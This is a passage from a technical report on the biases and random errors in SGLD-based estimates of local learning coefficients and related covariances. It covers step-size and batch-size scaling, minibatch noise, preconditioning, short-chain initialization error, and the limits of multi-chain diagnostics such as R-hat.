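The Wasserstein distance between the whole distributions combines the errors from all directions. For small steps, it is about (εa/8) · √d times the target's standard deviation in one direction. Fearnhead and colleagues note this √d growth when the accuracy in each direction is fixed. The relative error of the LLC estimate, by contrast, does not depend on d. The estimate is a sum of d equal contributions, each too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), so the total is too large by the same factor.

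The table gives the largest εa that meets various requirements when d is 11 million.

| Requirement | Largest εa | Scaling of ε |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate within 1% | 0.04 | independent of d |
| MALA accepts 57% of moves once settled | 0.012 | d^(−1/3) |
| MALA accepts 57% of first moves from w* | 0.0006 | d^(−1/2) |
| Wasserstein distance below 0.1 | 0.0002 | d^(−1/2) |
| LLC estimate within 1 of its correct value | 0.0000007 | 1/d |

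At εa = 0.04, the LLC estimate is right to within 1%, even though the chain's distribution and the target overlap so little that one could tell from a single draw which of them it came from. The excess loss has a standard deviation of only about 0.04% under the target, and the chain's average is 1% higher than the target's, a difference of more than 20 standard deviations.

Bounds that grow with √d therefore matter if a researcher claims that the draws represent the whole posterior. They are far too pessimistic for claims about the size of an LLC, the ratio of two LLCs, or a BIF between two losses that depend on all d directions, because the relative bias in these cases doesn't depend on d. The absolute bias does grow with d, so a claim that two checkpoints differ by some small absolute amount requires ε to fall as 1/d, unless the biases at the two checkpoints cancel.

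Minibatch gradients don't change this conclusion if each direction has the same gradient variance. Paulin and Whalley extend their example of rare, large gradient errors to d independent directions. When ε falls as d^(−1/2), the Wasserstein distance stays bounded if the errors are Gaussian, but it can grow as d^(1/4) if they are rare and large with the same variance. For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate has the same relative bias in both cases.

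All this assumes that the added directions resemble the old ones. A larger network may also have sharper directions or noisier gradients, which would require smaller steps, so the parameter count alone doesn't determine ε.

### Dataset size and the 1/N rule

For an ordinary posterior from N data points, the curvature of U is about Nμ in a direction where the average loss has curvature μ. The chain diverges if ε reaches 4/(Nμ), so a natural choice is ε = η/N for some fixed η. Fearnhead and colleagues call this a simple heuristic that practitioners often use. It also shrinks ε at the same rate as the posterior variance.

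Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that this rule fails for large N. The single-direction formula gives the reason. If c is the variance of the per-example gradients and m is the batch size, the chain's variance is

v = [ 1/(Nμ) + ηc/(4mμ) ] / (1 − ημ/4).

The first term in the square brackets is the variance of the posterior, which falls as 1/N. The second comes from minibatch error and doesn't depend on N. With enough data, the posterior becomes very narrow while the chain's distribution keeps almost the same width. Without injected noise, the update would be ordinary SGD with learning rate η/2 and only the second term would remain, so for large N, SGLD is nearly the same as SGD.

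Brosse and colleagues prove this for strongly convex problems in which each example's loss is convex and has bounded second to fourth derivatives. The Wasserstein distance between the SGLD and SGD distributions falls as N^(−1/2). In one-parameter linear regression, the distance between SGLD and the posterior stays above a positive constant.

They also simulated a logistic regression with two parameters and N data points, with N ranging from 100 to 100,000. The distance from the chain's average position to the best fit fell as 1/N with full gradients but levelled off for SGLD and SGD. This loss is not quadratic, so the excess spread also shifts the average position.

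Fearnhead and colleagues also justify the 1/N rule as a way to control the variance of the minibatch gradient, and it does keep that variance from growing with N. But in each step, minibatch error contributes a variance of η²c/(4m), while the injected noise contributes only η/N, so the minibatch error dominates once N is large.

Keeping the relative bias fixed requires ε/m to fall as 1/N². Brosse and colleagues therefore suggest making ε proportional to N^(−b) and m proportional to N^a, with a + b = 2. One can keep m fixed and make ε proportional to 1/N², or make ε proportional to 1/N and m proportional to N. In either case, the total computation is proportional to N.

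### The rule for a tempered posterior

For the localized tempered posterior, nβ replaces N, so the 1/N rule becomes ε = η/(nβ). The minibatch part of the relative bias is then about η · nβ · c/(4m). The table shows one direction's contribution to the LLC estimate with η = 0.1, m = 100, μ = c = 1 and negligible γ. The correct value is 0.50 in every row.

| nβ | ε | SGLD | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
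| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 129 | 0.51 |

In the last rows, the contribution is approximately η · nβ · c/(8m). The curvature μ cancels, so the estimate measures gradient noise rather than the shape of the loss.

Published settings can be far from this regime. In Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, η was about 0.0009, and the minibatch part was about 0.05% for a direction with c = 1. With a million training images and the same η and m, nβ would rise to about 72,000 and the minibatch part to 0.8%. With Hoogland and colleagues' choice of nβ, the minibatch part doesn't depend on the dataset size.

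### Control variates

Brosse and colleagues found that a different gradient estimate avoids the problem. It computes the full gradient once at a reference point ŵ and then uses minibatches only to estimate how the gradient changes from there:

nβ · ∇L_n(ŵ) + (nβ/m) · Σ_{i in B_t} [ ∇ℓ_i(w_t) − ∇ℓ_i(ŵ) ] + γ(w_t − w*).

This is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. Brosse and colleagues prove that, under the 1/N rule, the resulting chain approaches the posterior as N grows. In their logistic regression, the chain's error fell as 1/N, as did the full-gradient chain's. For an LLC estimate, w* is the obvious reference point. The method then needs one pass through the data at the start and about twice as many gradient computations per step.

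The benefit of control variates depends on the chain staying near the reference point ŵ. Fearnhead and colleagues bound the gradient variance by a constant times ‖w − ŵ‖² · N²/m. In a regular model, the squared distance is of order 1/N, which reduces the bound from order N²/m to order N/m. In the flat directions of a degenerate minimum, only γ limits the distance, and more data doesn't reduce it. Far from ŵ, control variates can be noisier than plain minibatch gradients.

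They can also have no effect. In the earlier example of a model that predicts u² for every input, all the per-example gradients are zero at the minimum u = 0, so subtracting them leaves the noise unchanged.

### Treating minibatch error as part of the noise

Negrea and colleagues instead count the minibatch error as part of the noise that the sampler needs. They study a general update that includes SGD, SGLD and preconditioned versions of both. As the dataset size n grows, they scale the step size and batch size as powers of n, zoom in on a local optimum and speed up time to match. In this limit, the chain's path becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines a linear pull toward the centre with constant random noise. If this process has a stationary distribution, it is Gaussian, and its covariance is determined by the curvature, the minibatch noise and any noise the sampler adds.

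One can then choose settings that produce a desired covariance. For an ordinary posterior with μ = c = 1 in every direction, let f be the variance of the injected noise as a fraction of what SGLD normally uses. In the limit, the chain has the correct variance if

f + εn²/(4m) = 1.

With f = 1/2, for example, ε should be 2m/n². With f = 0 and ε = 4m/n², the method is plain SGD, and it still samples with the correct covariance. Both step sizes scale as m/n², as in the rule of Brosse and colleagues.

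When curvature differs between directions, the method also needs a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the steps in different directions. If the model cannot reproduce the data distribution, gradient covariance and curvature no longer match, and some of these settings sample from something other than the posterior. Negrea and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since it can make uncertainty estimates more robust to a wrong model, but it would change what an LLC estimate measures.

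Their theory predicted the behaviour of small regressions fairly well. In a logistic regression with a million observations, it predicted that preconditioned chains would need one or two passes through the data per effectively independent draw, and they needed between 1.0 and 2.3. For SGD without preconditioning, it predicted 480 passes, and the measured value was 150. In a Poisson regression with 25 parameters, the versions without preconditioning diverged at comparable step sizes.

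The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it does require:

- independent observations and log-likelihoods with continuous second derivatives;
- local optima that converge to a single point as n grows;
- bounds on the moments of the gradient at that point, and of the largest second derivative anywhere in parameter space;
- convergence of the average curvature and gradient covariance near that point.

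ReLU networks fail the first condition. Deep linear networks with two or more layers fail the third, because their second derivatives are unbounded. The theorem also keeps the number of parameters fixed as n grows.

### Scaling limits at degenerate minima

A degenerate minimum makes the theorem's result much less useful, though it doesn't by itself violate the assumptions. The limiting process has no restoring pull in directions with zero curvature, so it diffuses along them indefinitely and has no stationary distribution. The Gaussian pull toward w* doesn't prevent this, because γ becomes negligible relative to nβ in the limit. The results on stationary covariance require a restoring pull in every direction, so they don't describe where an LLC chain settles.

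Other scaling limits are possible, at least informally. The model that predicts u² has excess loss ½u⁴, so a typical draw has size (nβ)^(−1/4), much larger than the (nβ)^(−1/2) of a quadratic direction. If we write u = x/(nβ)^(1/4), ignore γ and use exact gradients, the update becomes

x_{t+1} = x_t − τx_t³ + √τ · η_t, where τ = ε√(nβ).

For small τ, this approximates a process with a cubic restoring force and a non-Gaussian stationary density proportional to exp(−x⁴/2). Keeping τ fixed requires ε to shrink only as (nβ)^(−1/2). The minibatch error becomes negligible if ε shrinks faster than m/(nβ)^(3/2), compared with m/(nβ)² for a quadratic direction. The quadratic directions therefore set the stricter limit in a network with both kinds.

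This is only a scaling argument, and it ignores the rare escapes that a quartic loss allows. For a loss such as u²v⁴, no single magnification works, because the valley's width in each direction depends on the position along the other.

### RMSProp preconditioning

Unequal curvatures create a separate problem for the step size. In the earlier three-group example with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the curvatures of U are about 1,000, 11 and 1.1. With ε = 0.0001, the chain's position decorrelates in about 20 steps in the sharpest directions and about 18,000 in the flattest. Larger steps would speed up decorrelation in the flat directions but make the chain unstable in the sharp ones.

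MALA has the same difficulty. Roberts and Rosenthal (2001) showed in *Optimal Scaling for Various Metropolis–Hastings Algorithms* that its efficiency depends on the sixth moment of the directions' inverse widths, so the narrowest directions have a disproportionate effect. In the three-group example, the 100 narrowest of the 11,100 directions would almost entirely determine MALA's step size.

Preconditioning gives flatter directions longer steps. The ideal preconditioner is the inverse of the curvature matrix, which is impractical for a large network and doesn't exist for a loss with zero curvatures. RMSProp, a rule from ordinary training, uses recent gradient sizes instead. For each weight j, it keeps a running average V_j of the squared minibatch gradient ĝ_j and scales the step by G_j:

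V_j ← ρV_j + (1 − ρ)ĝ_j², G_j = 1/(√V_j + κ),

where ρ is slightly below 1 and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If G_j depends on the weights, a sampler based on this rule needs the update

w_j ← w_j − (ε/2) · (G_j ĝ_j − Γ_j) + √(εG_j) · η_j, with Γ_j = ∂G_j/∂w_j.

RMSProp reduces the differences in curvature but doesn't remove them. In the three-group example with m = 100, c = μ and each weight aligned with one direction, it reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from about 900 to 13. RMSProp works less well when directions combine many weights. For the loss (u + v)², both weights have the same gradients, so RMSProp scales them equally and the ratio doesn't change.

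Fearnhead and colleagues include the correction term Γ in their general recipe for preconditioned samplers. Ordinary training doesn't need Γ, so code that only adds noise to an existing RMSProp routine omits it. Computing Γ also requires derivatives of G, which in turn require second derivatives of the loss.

Omitting Γ changes the sampled distribution even with very small steps and exact gradients. In one dimension, if V adapts as fast as the chain moves, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−U)/G instead of exp(−U). Since G is small where gradients are large, the chain spends too much time high on the sides of the valley, and the LLC estimate is too high. In the three-group example, the variance would be about 8% too large in the sharpest directions and 44% too large in the flattest ones. The effect is smaller if V averages over many more steps than the chain needs to cross the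 valley, because G then hardly changes.

A simple remedy is to estimate G during burn-in and keep it fixed afterward. Γ is then exactly zero, so the preconditioner no longer changes the target. G must still multiply both the gradient of the loss and the pull toward w*. Otherwise, the effective localization strength for weight j is γ/G_j instead of γ, and the chain samples from a different target.

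## Error from short and correlated chains

Shortening the steps reduces sampler bias but slows the chain down, which increases two other errors. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) call these initialization error, which is leftover burn-in, and Monte Carlo error, which is the random error of a finite average. They advise shrinking the steps only until discretization error is smaller than both. An LLC estimate also contains an error from measuring the loss at the starting point.

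### Correlated draws

Successive SGLD draws are close together, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones. The autocorrelation ρ_k is the correlation between values recorded k steps apart. For S recorded values with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size and the Monte Carlo standard error are

ESS = S / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …), MCSE = σ/√ESS.

These formulas assume that the chain has settled. The MCSE of an LLC estimate is nβ times the MCSE of the average loss, and Ji and colleagues compute it this way. In their most carefully checked experiments, they required an ESS of at least 400, which makes the MCSE at most one twentieth of σ.

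In a quadratic direction, each update multiplies the influence of earlier positions by r = 1 − εa/2, where a = nβμ + γ as before, so positions k steps apart have correlation r^k. This correlation falls to 1/e, or 37%, after about 2/(εa) steps, which is the relaxation time. The loss depends on w², so its autocorrelation is r^(2k) and it decorrelates in half as many steps. Summing the loss autocorrelations gives an ESS for the loss of about S·εa/2, or one effective draw per relaxation time.

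The table shows relaxation times in steps for the three curvatures used earlier, with ε = 0.0001 and nβ = 1,000.

| Curvature μ | γ = 100 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 18,000 |

Raising γ from 1 to 100 makes the flattest directions relax 90 times faster, but it also lowers the perfect sampler's estimate in the three-group example from 959 to 96. A researcher who raises γ until the chains relax quickly is therefore estimating a different quantity, which is easier to estimate.

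For the direction with μ = 1 and γ = 100, a thousand draws give about as much precision as 57 independent ones. The direction contributes 0.47 to the LLC estimate, with an MCSE of 0.09. Treating the draws as independent would give an MCSE of 0.02. With 100 such directions, the contribution is 47 and the MCSE is 0.9, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. In a large network, the random error of an LLC estimate can therefore be a tiny fraction of the estimate.

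High autocorrelation also means that measuring every state adds little information. In this example, recording the loss only at every tenth step lowers the ESS by only about 9%. The saved compute matters most for BIFs, which need many separate losses at each draw.

### Runs that start at the minimum

An LLC chain starts at w*, where its spread is zero, and the spread takes time to build up. After s updates, the variance in one direction is

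ε · (1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r^(2(s−1))) = v · (1 − r^(2s)), where v = ε/(1 − r²).

Here v is the stationary variance. Multiplying the variance by ½nβμ and averaging over the S states before each update gives Ji and colleagues' exact expected LLC estimate:

½ Σ_i nβμ_i v_i · [ 1 − (1 − r_i^(2S)) / (S(1 − r_i²)) ].

The formula assumes a quadratic loss, a start at the minimum and exact gradients. Minibatch noise with constant variance would increase v_i but not change the factor in square brackets. That factor is close to 1 if the run is much longer than the relaxation time and close to 0 if it is much shorter, so short runs mostly miss the flat directions.

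The next table applies the formula to the three-group example. Two columns use only the last 10% of steps, as Lau and colleagues did in their ResNet18 runs.

| Steps | γ = 100, last 10% | γ = 1, last 10% | γ = 1, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 187 | 124 |
| 3,000 | 97 | 608 | 440 |
| 30,000 | 97 | 941 | 814 |
| 300,000 | 97 | 960 | 945 |
| Perfect sampler | 96 | 959 | 959 |

At γ = 1, the estimate from a 3,000-step run is 37% too low even when the first 90% of the run is discarded. By then the sharp directions have long since settled, and the expected loss rises by only about 3% over the last 300 steps, which is easy to mistake for a plateau in the loss trace. Ji and colleagues found that the loss was still rising in most of their Pythia-1B runs.

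In directions where the run is much too short for the chain to relax, the variance after s steps is about εs, and γ hardly affects it. If this holds in every direction, averaging over all S steps gives about nβεS/4 times the Hessian trace. Run length then acts as a hidden localization strength of about 1/(εs). For the ResNet18 settings (ε = 2×10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps), this is about 1,750 in the middle of the retained window, although the nominal γ was 1. If the loss were quadratic, a direction would contribute half its full amount at a curvature of 0.0002 under a perfect sampler, but only at about 0.26 in the actual run. The flattest directions would need some ten million steps to relax, so these estimates depend on run length as much as on any stated setting.

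Sommer and colleagues also start their chains from trained networks, but they advise against collecting draws immediately, because in high dimensions nearly all of the probability lies away from the point of highest density. They run 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning before 10,000 steps of sampling, with two gradient evaluations per step. Their sampler differs from SGLD, so these numbers don't transfer, but they use far more steps for settling than the ResNet18 runs did.

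It can help to start every chain at a random draw from the localizing Gaussian instead of at w*, as Ji and colleagues did in one experiment. Flat directions then begin with nearly the right spread, while sharp directions begin with too much and lose it quickly. In the three-group example with γ = 1, SGLD started this way would give 1,192 after 3,000 steps, keeping the last 10%, and 962 after 30,000. For a quadratic loss, the expected estimate approaches the settled value from below when chains start at w* and from above when they start at random draws, so comparing the two shows how much initialization error could remain. In a real network, a draw from a wide Gaussian may land where the loss is very large and SGLD is unstable. Ji and colleagues used a narrow Gaussian and a sampler with an accept-reject test.

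Discarding more early steps reduces initialization error but leaves fewer draws. In an older version of *devinterp*, Timaeus' Python library for these estimates, the plots for choosing step size and temperature average only the last 50 steps by default. In a direction with a relaxation time of 18 steps, those 50 steps are worth about three independent draws per chain.

### The starting loss

If the starting loss L_n(w*) comes from one minibatch of m examples whose losses have standard deviation σ_ℓ, the resulting error in the LLC estimate has standard deviation

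nβ · σ_ℓ/√m.

With nβ = 1,000, σ_ℓ = 1 and m = 100, this error is 100 units, far more than the other random errors in the examples above. Neither running longer chains nor averaging chains that share the same starting loss reduces it. It shifts the estimates from those chains equally, so they can agree closely and still be wrong by 100. If four chains each use their own minibatch, the error of their average falls to 50.

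The guide *Learning coefficient estimation* points out that the sampled losses also come from minibatches. But averaging 300 of them, each from a fresh minibatch, reduces the error from 100 units to about 6. The starting loss is a single, unaveraged number unless the researcher provides it.

One pass over the whole dataset at w* fixes this with little compute, since it gives L_n(w*) exactly, up to rounding. If one also stores the loss on each example during that pass, one can subtract from each later minibatch loss the starting loss on the same examples. The differences between easy and hard examples then cancel, leaving only the differences in how much their losses changed. Covariances require neither step, because a constant error in the starting loss does not affect them.

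The current library, *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), returns an average LLC, an LLC for each chain and the loss at every step. Its introductory documentation doesn't specify how the code computes the starting loss, but a user can recover it by dividing a chain's LLC by nβ and subtracting the result from the average loss over the steps used for that LLC. The difference between this number and the loss on the full dataset is the error in the starting loss. Ji and colleagues similarly checked their stored starting losses against a separate evaluation, and the two agreed to within 0.0000008, which is negligible at their nβ of 1.77.

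At nβ = 30, the value in the documentation's example, a single minibatch of 100 with σ_ℓ = 1 would cause an error of only 3 units. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large an LLC or difference between LLCs a researcher wants to detect.

### Standard errors across chains

Calculating an MCSE from one chain requires estimating its autocorrelations, and we can't estimate correlations that last longer than the chain itself. Running C independent chains avoids this problem. If their LLC estimates have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√C, however correlated the draws within each chain are.

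With few chains, s is itself uncertain. A 95% confidence interval therefore uses a multiplier t from Student's distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the familiar 1.96:

average ± t · s/√C.

| Chains C | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 s |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |
| 16 | 2.13 | 0.53 s |

Going from 4 chains to 16 makes the interval a third as wide, rather than half as wide as expected from √C alone. Using 1.96 with four chains gives an interval that contains the chains' long-run average about 86% of the time rather than 95%. The calculation assumes the chains' estimates are roughly normally distributed, which may fail if a few chains make large excursions.

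These intervals cover only errors that differ between chains. In the three-group example with γ = 1, 3,000 steps and exact gradients, separate chains would give estimates around 608 with a standard deviation of about 19, whereas a perfect sampler would give 959. Four chains would typically give an interval from 578 to 638, and sixteen an interval from 598 to 618. Adding chains narrows the interval but doesn't move it towards 959, because all the chains are equally short. For a fixed total number of steps, it is therefore better to make each chain long enough to settle before adding more.

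Sharing random numbers between chains can also hide errors. In Ji and colleagues' sweep over Pythia-1B's components, the two chains in each run used different injected noise but the same minibatches in the same order. The data consisted of 128 strings in batches of 8, so both chains cycled through the same 16 batches. Any error from that order affects both chains, so the difference between them doesn't show it.

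Shared random numbers can be useful in comparisons. If each chain uses the same noise at both checkpoints, one can subtract the estimates chain by chain, which cancels the errors they share, and calculate the standard error of the differences. Combining the checkpoints' separate standard errors as if they were independent could make the error of the difference look too large or too small. Ji and colleagues compared a joint LLC estimate for eight attention heads (3.90) with the sum of the heads' separate estimates (4.14). The difference was 5.7 times an error bound that allowed for shared seeds.

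### Why covariances need more draws

Suppose a loss depends equally on d independent quadratic directions. With N independent draws, the estimate of the average excess loss has relative variance 2/(dN), which falls as directions are added. The estimate of the loss's variance has relative variance (2 + 12/d)/N, which stays above 2/N however many directions are added. Estimating the variance to the same relative precision as the mean therefore takes d + 6 times as many draws. That factor is 7 for one direction and about 1,000 for a thousand. It also applies to the covariance of two losses that depend on those directions in the same way, so a run that gives a precise LLC can give a BIF or susceptibility that is too noisy to use.

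Most pairs of losses vary together less closely than that, which makes matters worse. If two approximately Gaussian quantities have correlation R, the relative standard error of their sample covariance is

√( (1 + R²)/(R²N) ).

A relative error of 10% requires 500 independent draws at R = 0.5, about 10,000 at R = 0.1 and a million at R = 0.01. If the draws are correlated, N becomes the effective sample size (ESS) of the product of the two centred quantities, which generally differs from the ESS of either one alone.

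The examples in the *DevInterp* documentation use four chains of 200 draws. If those 800 draws were worth 200 independent ones, the sample correlation between unrelated losses would have a standard deviation of 0.07, and the largest correlation among a million unrelated pairs would typically be about 0.34. A researcher who lists the most influential training examples for a query is doing this kind of search. Noise can also flip the sign of a susceptibility, which matters when the interpretation depends on the sign. If the true correlation is 0.05, 200 independent draws give the wrong sign about 24% of the time.

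Averaging over many examples may not reduce the error much, because all the entries in the covariance matrix are estimated from the same draws and their errors are correlated. A covariance matrix estimated from 800 draws has a rank of at most 799, even if it has millions of rows. Its clusters or principal components can therefore come partly from the particular draws. Repeating the analysis with separate chains is a more convincing check than splitting the examples from one set of chains.

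### Pooling chains whose means differ

One can estimate a covariance from several chains by averaging the covariances within them, or by pooling all the draws first, as Kreer and colleagues do. For C chains of equal length, dividing by the number of draws throughout,

pooled covariance = average within-chain covariance + (1/C) Σ_c (x̄_c − x̄)(ȳ_c − ȳ).

Here x̄_c and ȳ_c are the means of the two quantities in chain c, and x̄ and ȳ are the overall means. The last term can dominate. Suppose that within each of four chains, two losses have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but both have chain means of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The within-chain covariance is zero, while the pooled covariance is 1.25 and the pooled correlation is 0.56. If the second loss's chain means were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead, the pooled correlation would be −0.56.

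A reply in a discussion of the online post *Interpreting complexity* recommends averaging the within-chain covariances if the chains are well behaved and have similar LLC estimates. It warns that the average may be misleading if those estimates differ significantly. Even when the chains have settled, subtracting each chain's own mean also removes slow variation that belongs to the posterior. If the two quantities whose covariance is being estimated decorrelate at the same rate, this makes the within-chain covariance too small by a fraction of about 1/ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size for the mean of one chain. With an ESS of 5, the estimate is about 20% too small.

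Pooling restores most of what averaging removes, leaving a shortfall of only about 5% with four settled chains. But the restored part is very noisy because it comes from four pairs of chain means. For unrelated quantities, the correlation across four pairs of means has a standard deviation of 0.58. If the chains have moved into different regions, the between-chain term also depends on how many chains happened to reach each region. Reporting the within-chain and between-chain terms separately would show how much of an influence score comes from differences between chains.

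A drift that all the chains share causes an error that neither method removes. If one loss rises steadily by A over the retained window and another rises by B, the drift adds AB/12 to their covariance within every chain. Two otherwise uncorrelated losses that each rise by two standard deviations would then have a correlation of 0.25. Since most losses rise as a chain moves away from w*, an unfinished burn-in can make many unrelated examples appear to influence one another. With several chains, one can subtract the average over chains at each step before computing the covariance, then multiply the result by C/(C − 1). This removes the shared drift, but the estimate still misses variation in flat directions that the chains haven't had time to explore.

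## What multi-chain diagnostics can and cannot detect

The standard test of a sampler is to run several chains and see whether they agree. If they do, the answer no longer depends much on the chains' random numbers or, if they started from different points, on where they started. Agreement gives no information about errors that all the chains share, and chains for estimating an LLC usually share their starting point, step size and minibatch size.

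### Building R-hat

R-hat measures agreement for one quantity at a time, such as the loss or a single weight. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be the variance of the chain means. Then

R-hat = √( (W + B)/W ) = √(1 + B/W).

If every chain has explored the same region thoroughly, B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. The four chains in the previous section have means of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a variance of 1 within each chain, so B is 1.67 and R-hat is 1.63.

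Gelman and Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 and accepted values up to about 1.1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) describes the version now in common use. It cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a drift that all the chains share counts as disagreement. It then replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws and converts the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, which stops a few extreme draws from dominating the variances. Finally, it repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which catches chains that have the same centre but different spreads. The reported R-hat is the larger of the two results. Vehtari and colleagues accept only values below 1.01 and recommend at least four chains and a total ESS of at least 400.

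Both tests of the new R-hat used sets of four chains with 1,000 draws each. In the first, one chain had a third of the variance of the others. In the second, the draws came from a distribution with infinite variance, and one chain was shifted by two units. The older split R-hat missed both faults, staying well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions of each test, while the new version detected them. Unequal variance between chains matters for BIFs and susceptibilities because they depend on the spread of the draws.

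Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compare the chains at each quantile of the distribution. They report that this detects some failures that other versions of R̂ miss, but they call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

Once chains have settled, B is about W divided by the ESS of one chain, so R-hat is about √(1 + 1/ESS). An R-hat below 1.1 therefore requires about 5 effective draws per chain, and one below 1.01 requires about 50. With four chains each split in half, 50 effective draws per half gives the total of 400.

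R-hat measures disagreement between chains relative to the spread of the draws, not the size of the estimate. Under the target distribution, the standard deviation of the excess loss is roughly 1/√λ times its mean. If λ is 5,000, a single draw typically differs from the mean by about 1.4%, so short chains can fail the R-hat threshold of 1.01 even when the random error in their LLC estimates is negligible.

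Minibatch losses can have the opposite effect and hide disagreement between chains. In the three-group example with γ = 1, if each chain runs for 3,000 steps and we keep the last 300 losses, the unsplit R-hat would be about 2 with exact losses. If each recorded loss instead comes from its own minibatch of 100 examples, and per-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, the minibatch noise makes W about 90 times larger. R-hat then falls to about 1.02, although the chains disagree as much as before. Evaluating every draw on the same examples avoids this problem.

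### Nested R-hat for many short chains

Graphics processors can run hundreds of chains at once for small models, so each chain can be very short. Ordinary R-hat works badly with many short chains. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) shows why by splitting the between-chain variance B into two parts. One part comes from differences between starting points and disappears as those starting points stop affecting the chains. The other comes from the random numbers within each chain, and only more draws per chain reduce it. In a two-dimensional example, 512 chains reached the desired accuracy with one draw each after burn-in, but ordinary R-hat could stay above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

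To compute nested R-hat, Margossian and colleagues start several chains from each of several points and compare the averages of these groups. With M chains in a group, the variance between averages due to random numbers falls by a factor of M, while the variance due to starting points doesn't change. If each chain contributes one draw, nested R-hat equals √(1 + 1/M) once the starting points no longer affect the chains. For 16 groups of 128 chains, they set the threshold at about 1.004, which leaves a very small allowance for the effect of the starting points.

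The method was tested on problems with up to 501 dimensions. Few researchers could run 2,048 chains of a large language model. With 4 groups of 4 chains and one draw per chain, the diagnostic would settle at 1.12, and a real difference between groups would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Chains that all start at the trained weights

If every chain starts at w*, the chains form a single group, so nested R-hat, which compares groups, can't be used. Ordinary R-hat can still be computed, but the between-chain variance B then comes entirely from the chains' different random numbers, so R-hat doesn't show whether the chains still depend on w*.

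Vehtari and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary sampling, where the first steps can pull all the chains toward the centre of the distribution, so they agree for a while before spreading out again. Chains used to estimate an LLC start at the centre.

Consider a network with 10,000 directions of curvature 1 and 100,000 of curvature 10⁻⁶, sampled with exact gradients at nβ = 100,000, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. A perfect sampler would give an estimate of 9,545. Four chains that start at w*, discard 1,000 steps and keep 3,000 would give about 5,140, because the flat directions need around two million steps to settle. The split R-hat for the loss would still be about 1.008, which is below the strictest common threshold.

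The chains agree on the loss because each one is missing nearly the same amount of it. A single flat weight behaves differently in each chain, but the total contribution of 100,000 such weights to the loss is almost the same. R-hat for one of those weights would be about 3, so computing it for individual weights as well as for the loss would reveal the problem.

Lau and colleagues used a check that can miss a bias shared by all chains. For an image classifier with 1.9 million weights, they repeated each chain four times and used the variation between runs as a proxy for the estimate's stability. Each chain had 400 steps, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100. At those settings, a flat direction takes about 2,000 steps to relax, so all four estimates could be too low by a similar amount.

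The usual advice is to start the chains at spread-out points. Margossian and colleagues prove, for a Gaussian target, that R-hat is reliable only if this spread is large enough relative to the initial bias. Chains that all start at w* have no spread but can have a large initial bias. In the example above, their starting loss is about 130 standard deviations below its average under the target.

In a large network, chains with widely different weights can still have similar losses. If each chain in the example starts at its own random draw from the localizing Gaussian, the weights differ widely, but the estimates are all near 10,130. A better test combines chains that give 5,140 with chains that give 10,130, which produces an R-hat of about 37.

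### Bias that every chain shares

Chains with the same step size and minibatch size have the same stationary distribution, so longer runs bring R-hat closer to 1 whether or not that distribution is the target. In the earlier example where the variance is 28% too large, four settled chains of 2,000 steps give the loss a split R-hat of about 1.01. Longer runs bring it closer to 1, but the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate stays at 0.64 instead of the correct 0.50.

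ESS has the same limitation and can even be higher for the more biased sampler. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019) demonstrate this in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, using a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 2 and 1 along its axes. They ran 10,000 steps from the centre with slightly noisy gradients, using step sizes h (ε in this report) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

ESS was highest at h = 1, although the draws were visibly too spread out. According to the formula for a quadratic loss, the variance at that step size is about a third too large in the narrow direction and 15% too large in the wide one. At h = 0.1, both errors are below 3%. At h = 0.001, the bias is negligible, but the chain moves so slowly that 10,000 steps give only as much information as one or two independent draws in the wide direction.

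### Comparing draws with the gradient of the target

Nemeth and Fearnhead recommend the kernel Stein discrepancy, which was lowest at h = 0.1. Unlike R-hat and ESS, it uses the target distribution as well as the draws. For one weight with target density proportional to exp(−U), integration by parts shows that

⟨ g′(w) − U′(w) · g(w) ⟩ = 0

for any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast. If the average over a chain's draws is clearly different from zero, the draws don't follow the target. With g(w) = w and U = aw²/2, the left side is 1 minus a times the variance. In the example with the inflated variance, it equals −0.28, so the bias is visible without knowing the correct answer.

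One function can miss an error that another would catch. The discrepancy therefore takes the worst case over a large family of functions, which one specifies by choosing a kernel k(w,w′), a measure of similarity between two points. Let U_j be the derivative of U with respect to weight j at w, and U′_j the same derivative at w′. For each weight, one averages

U_j U′_j k − U_j · ∂k/∂w′_j − U′_j · ∂k/∂w_j + ∂²k/∂w_j∂w′_j

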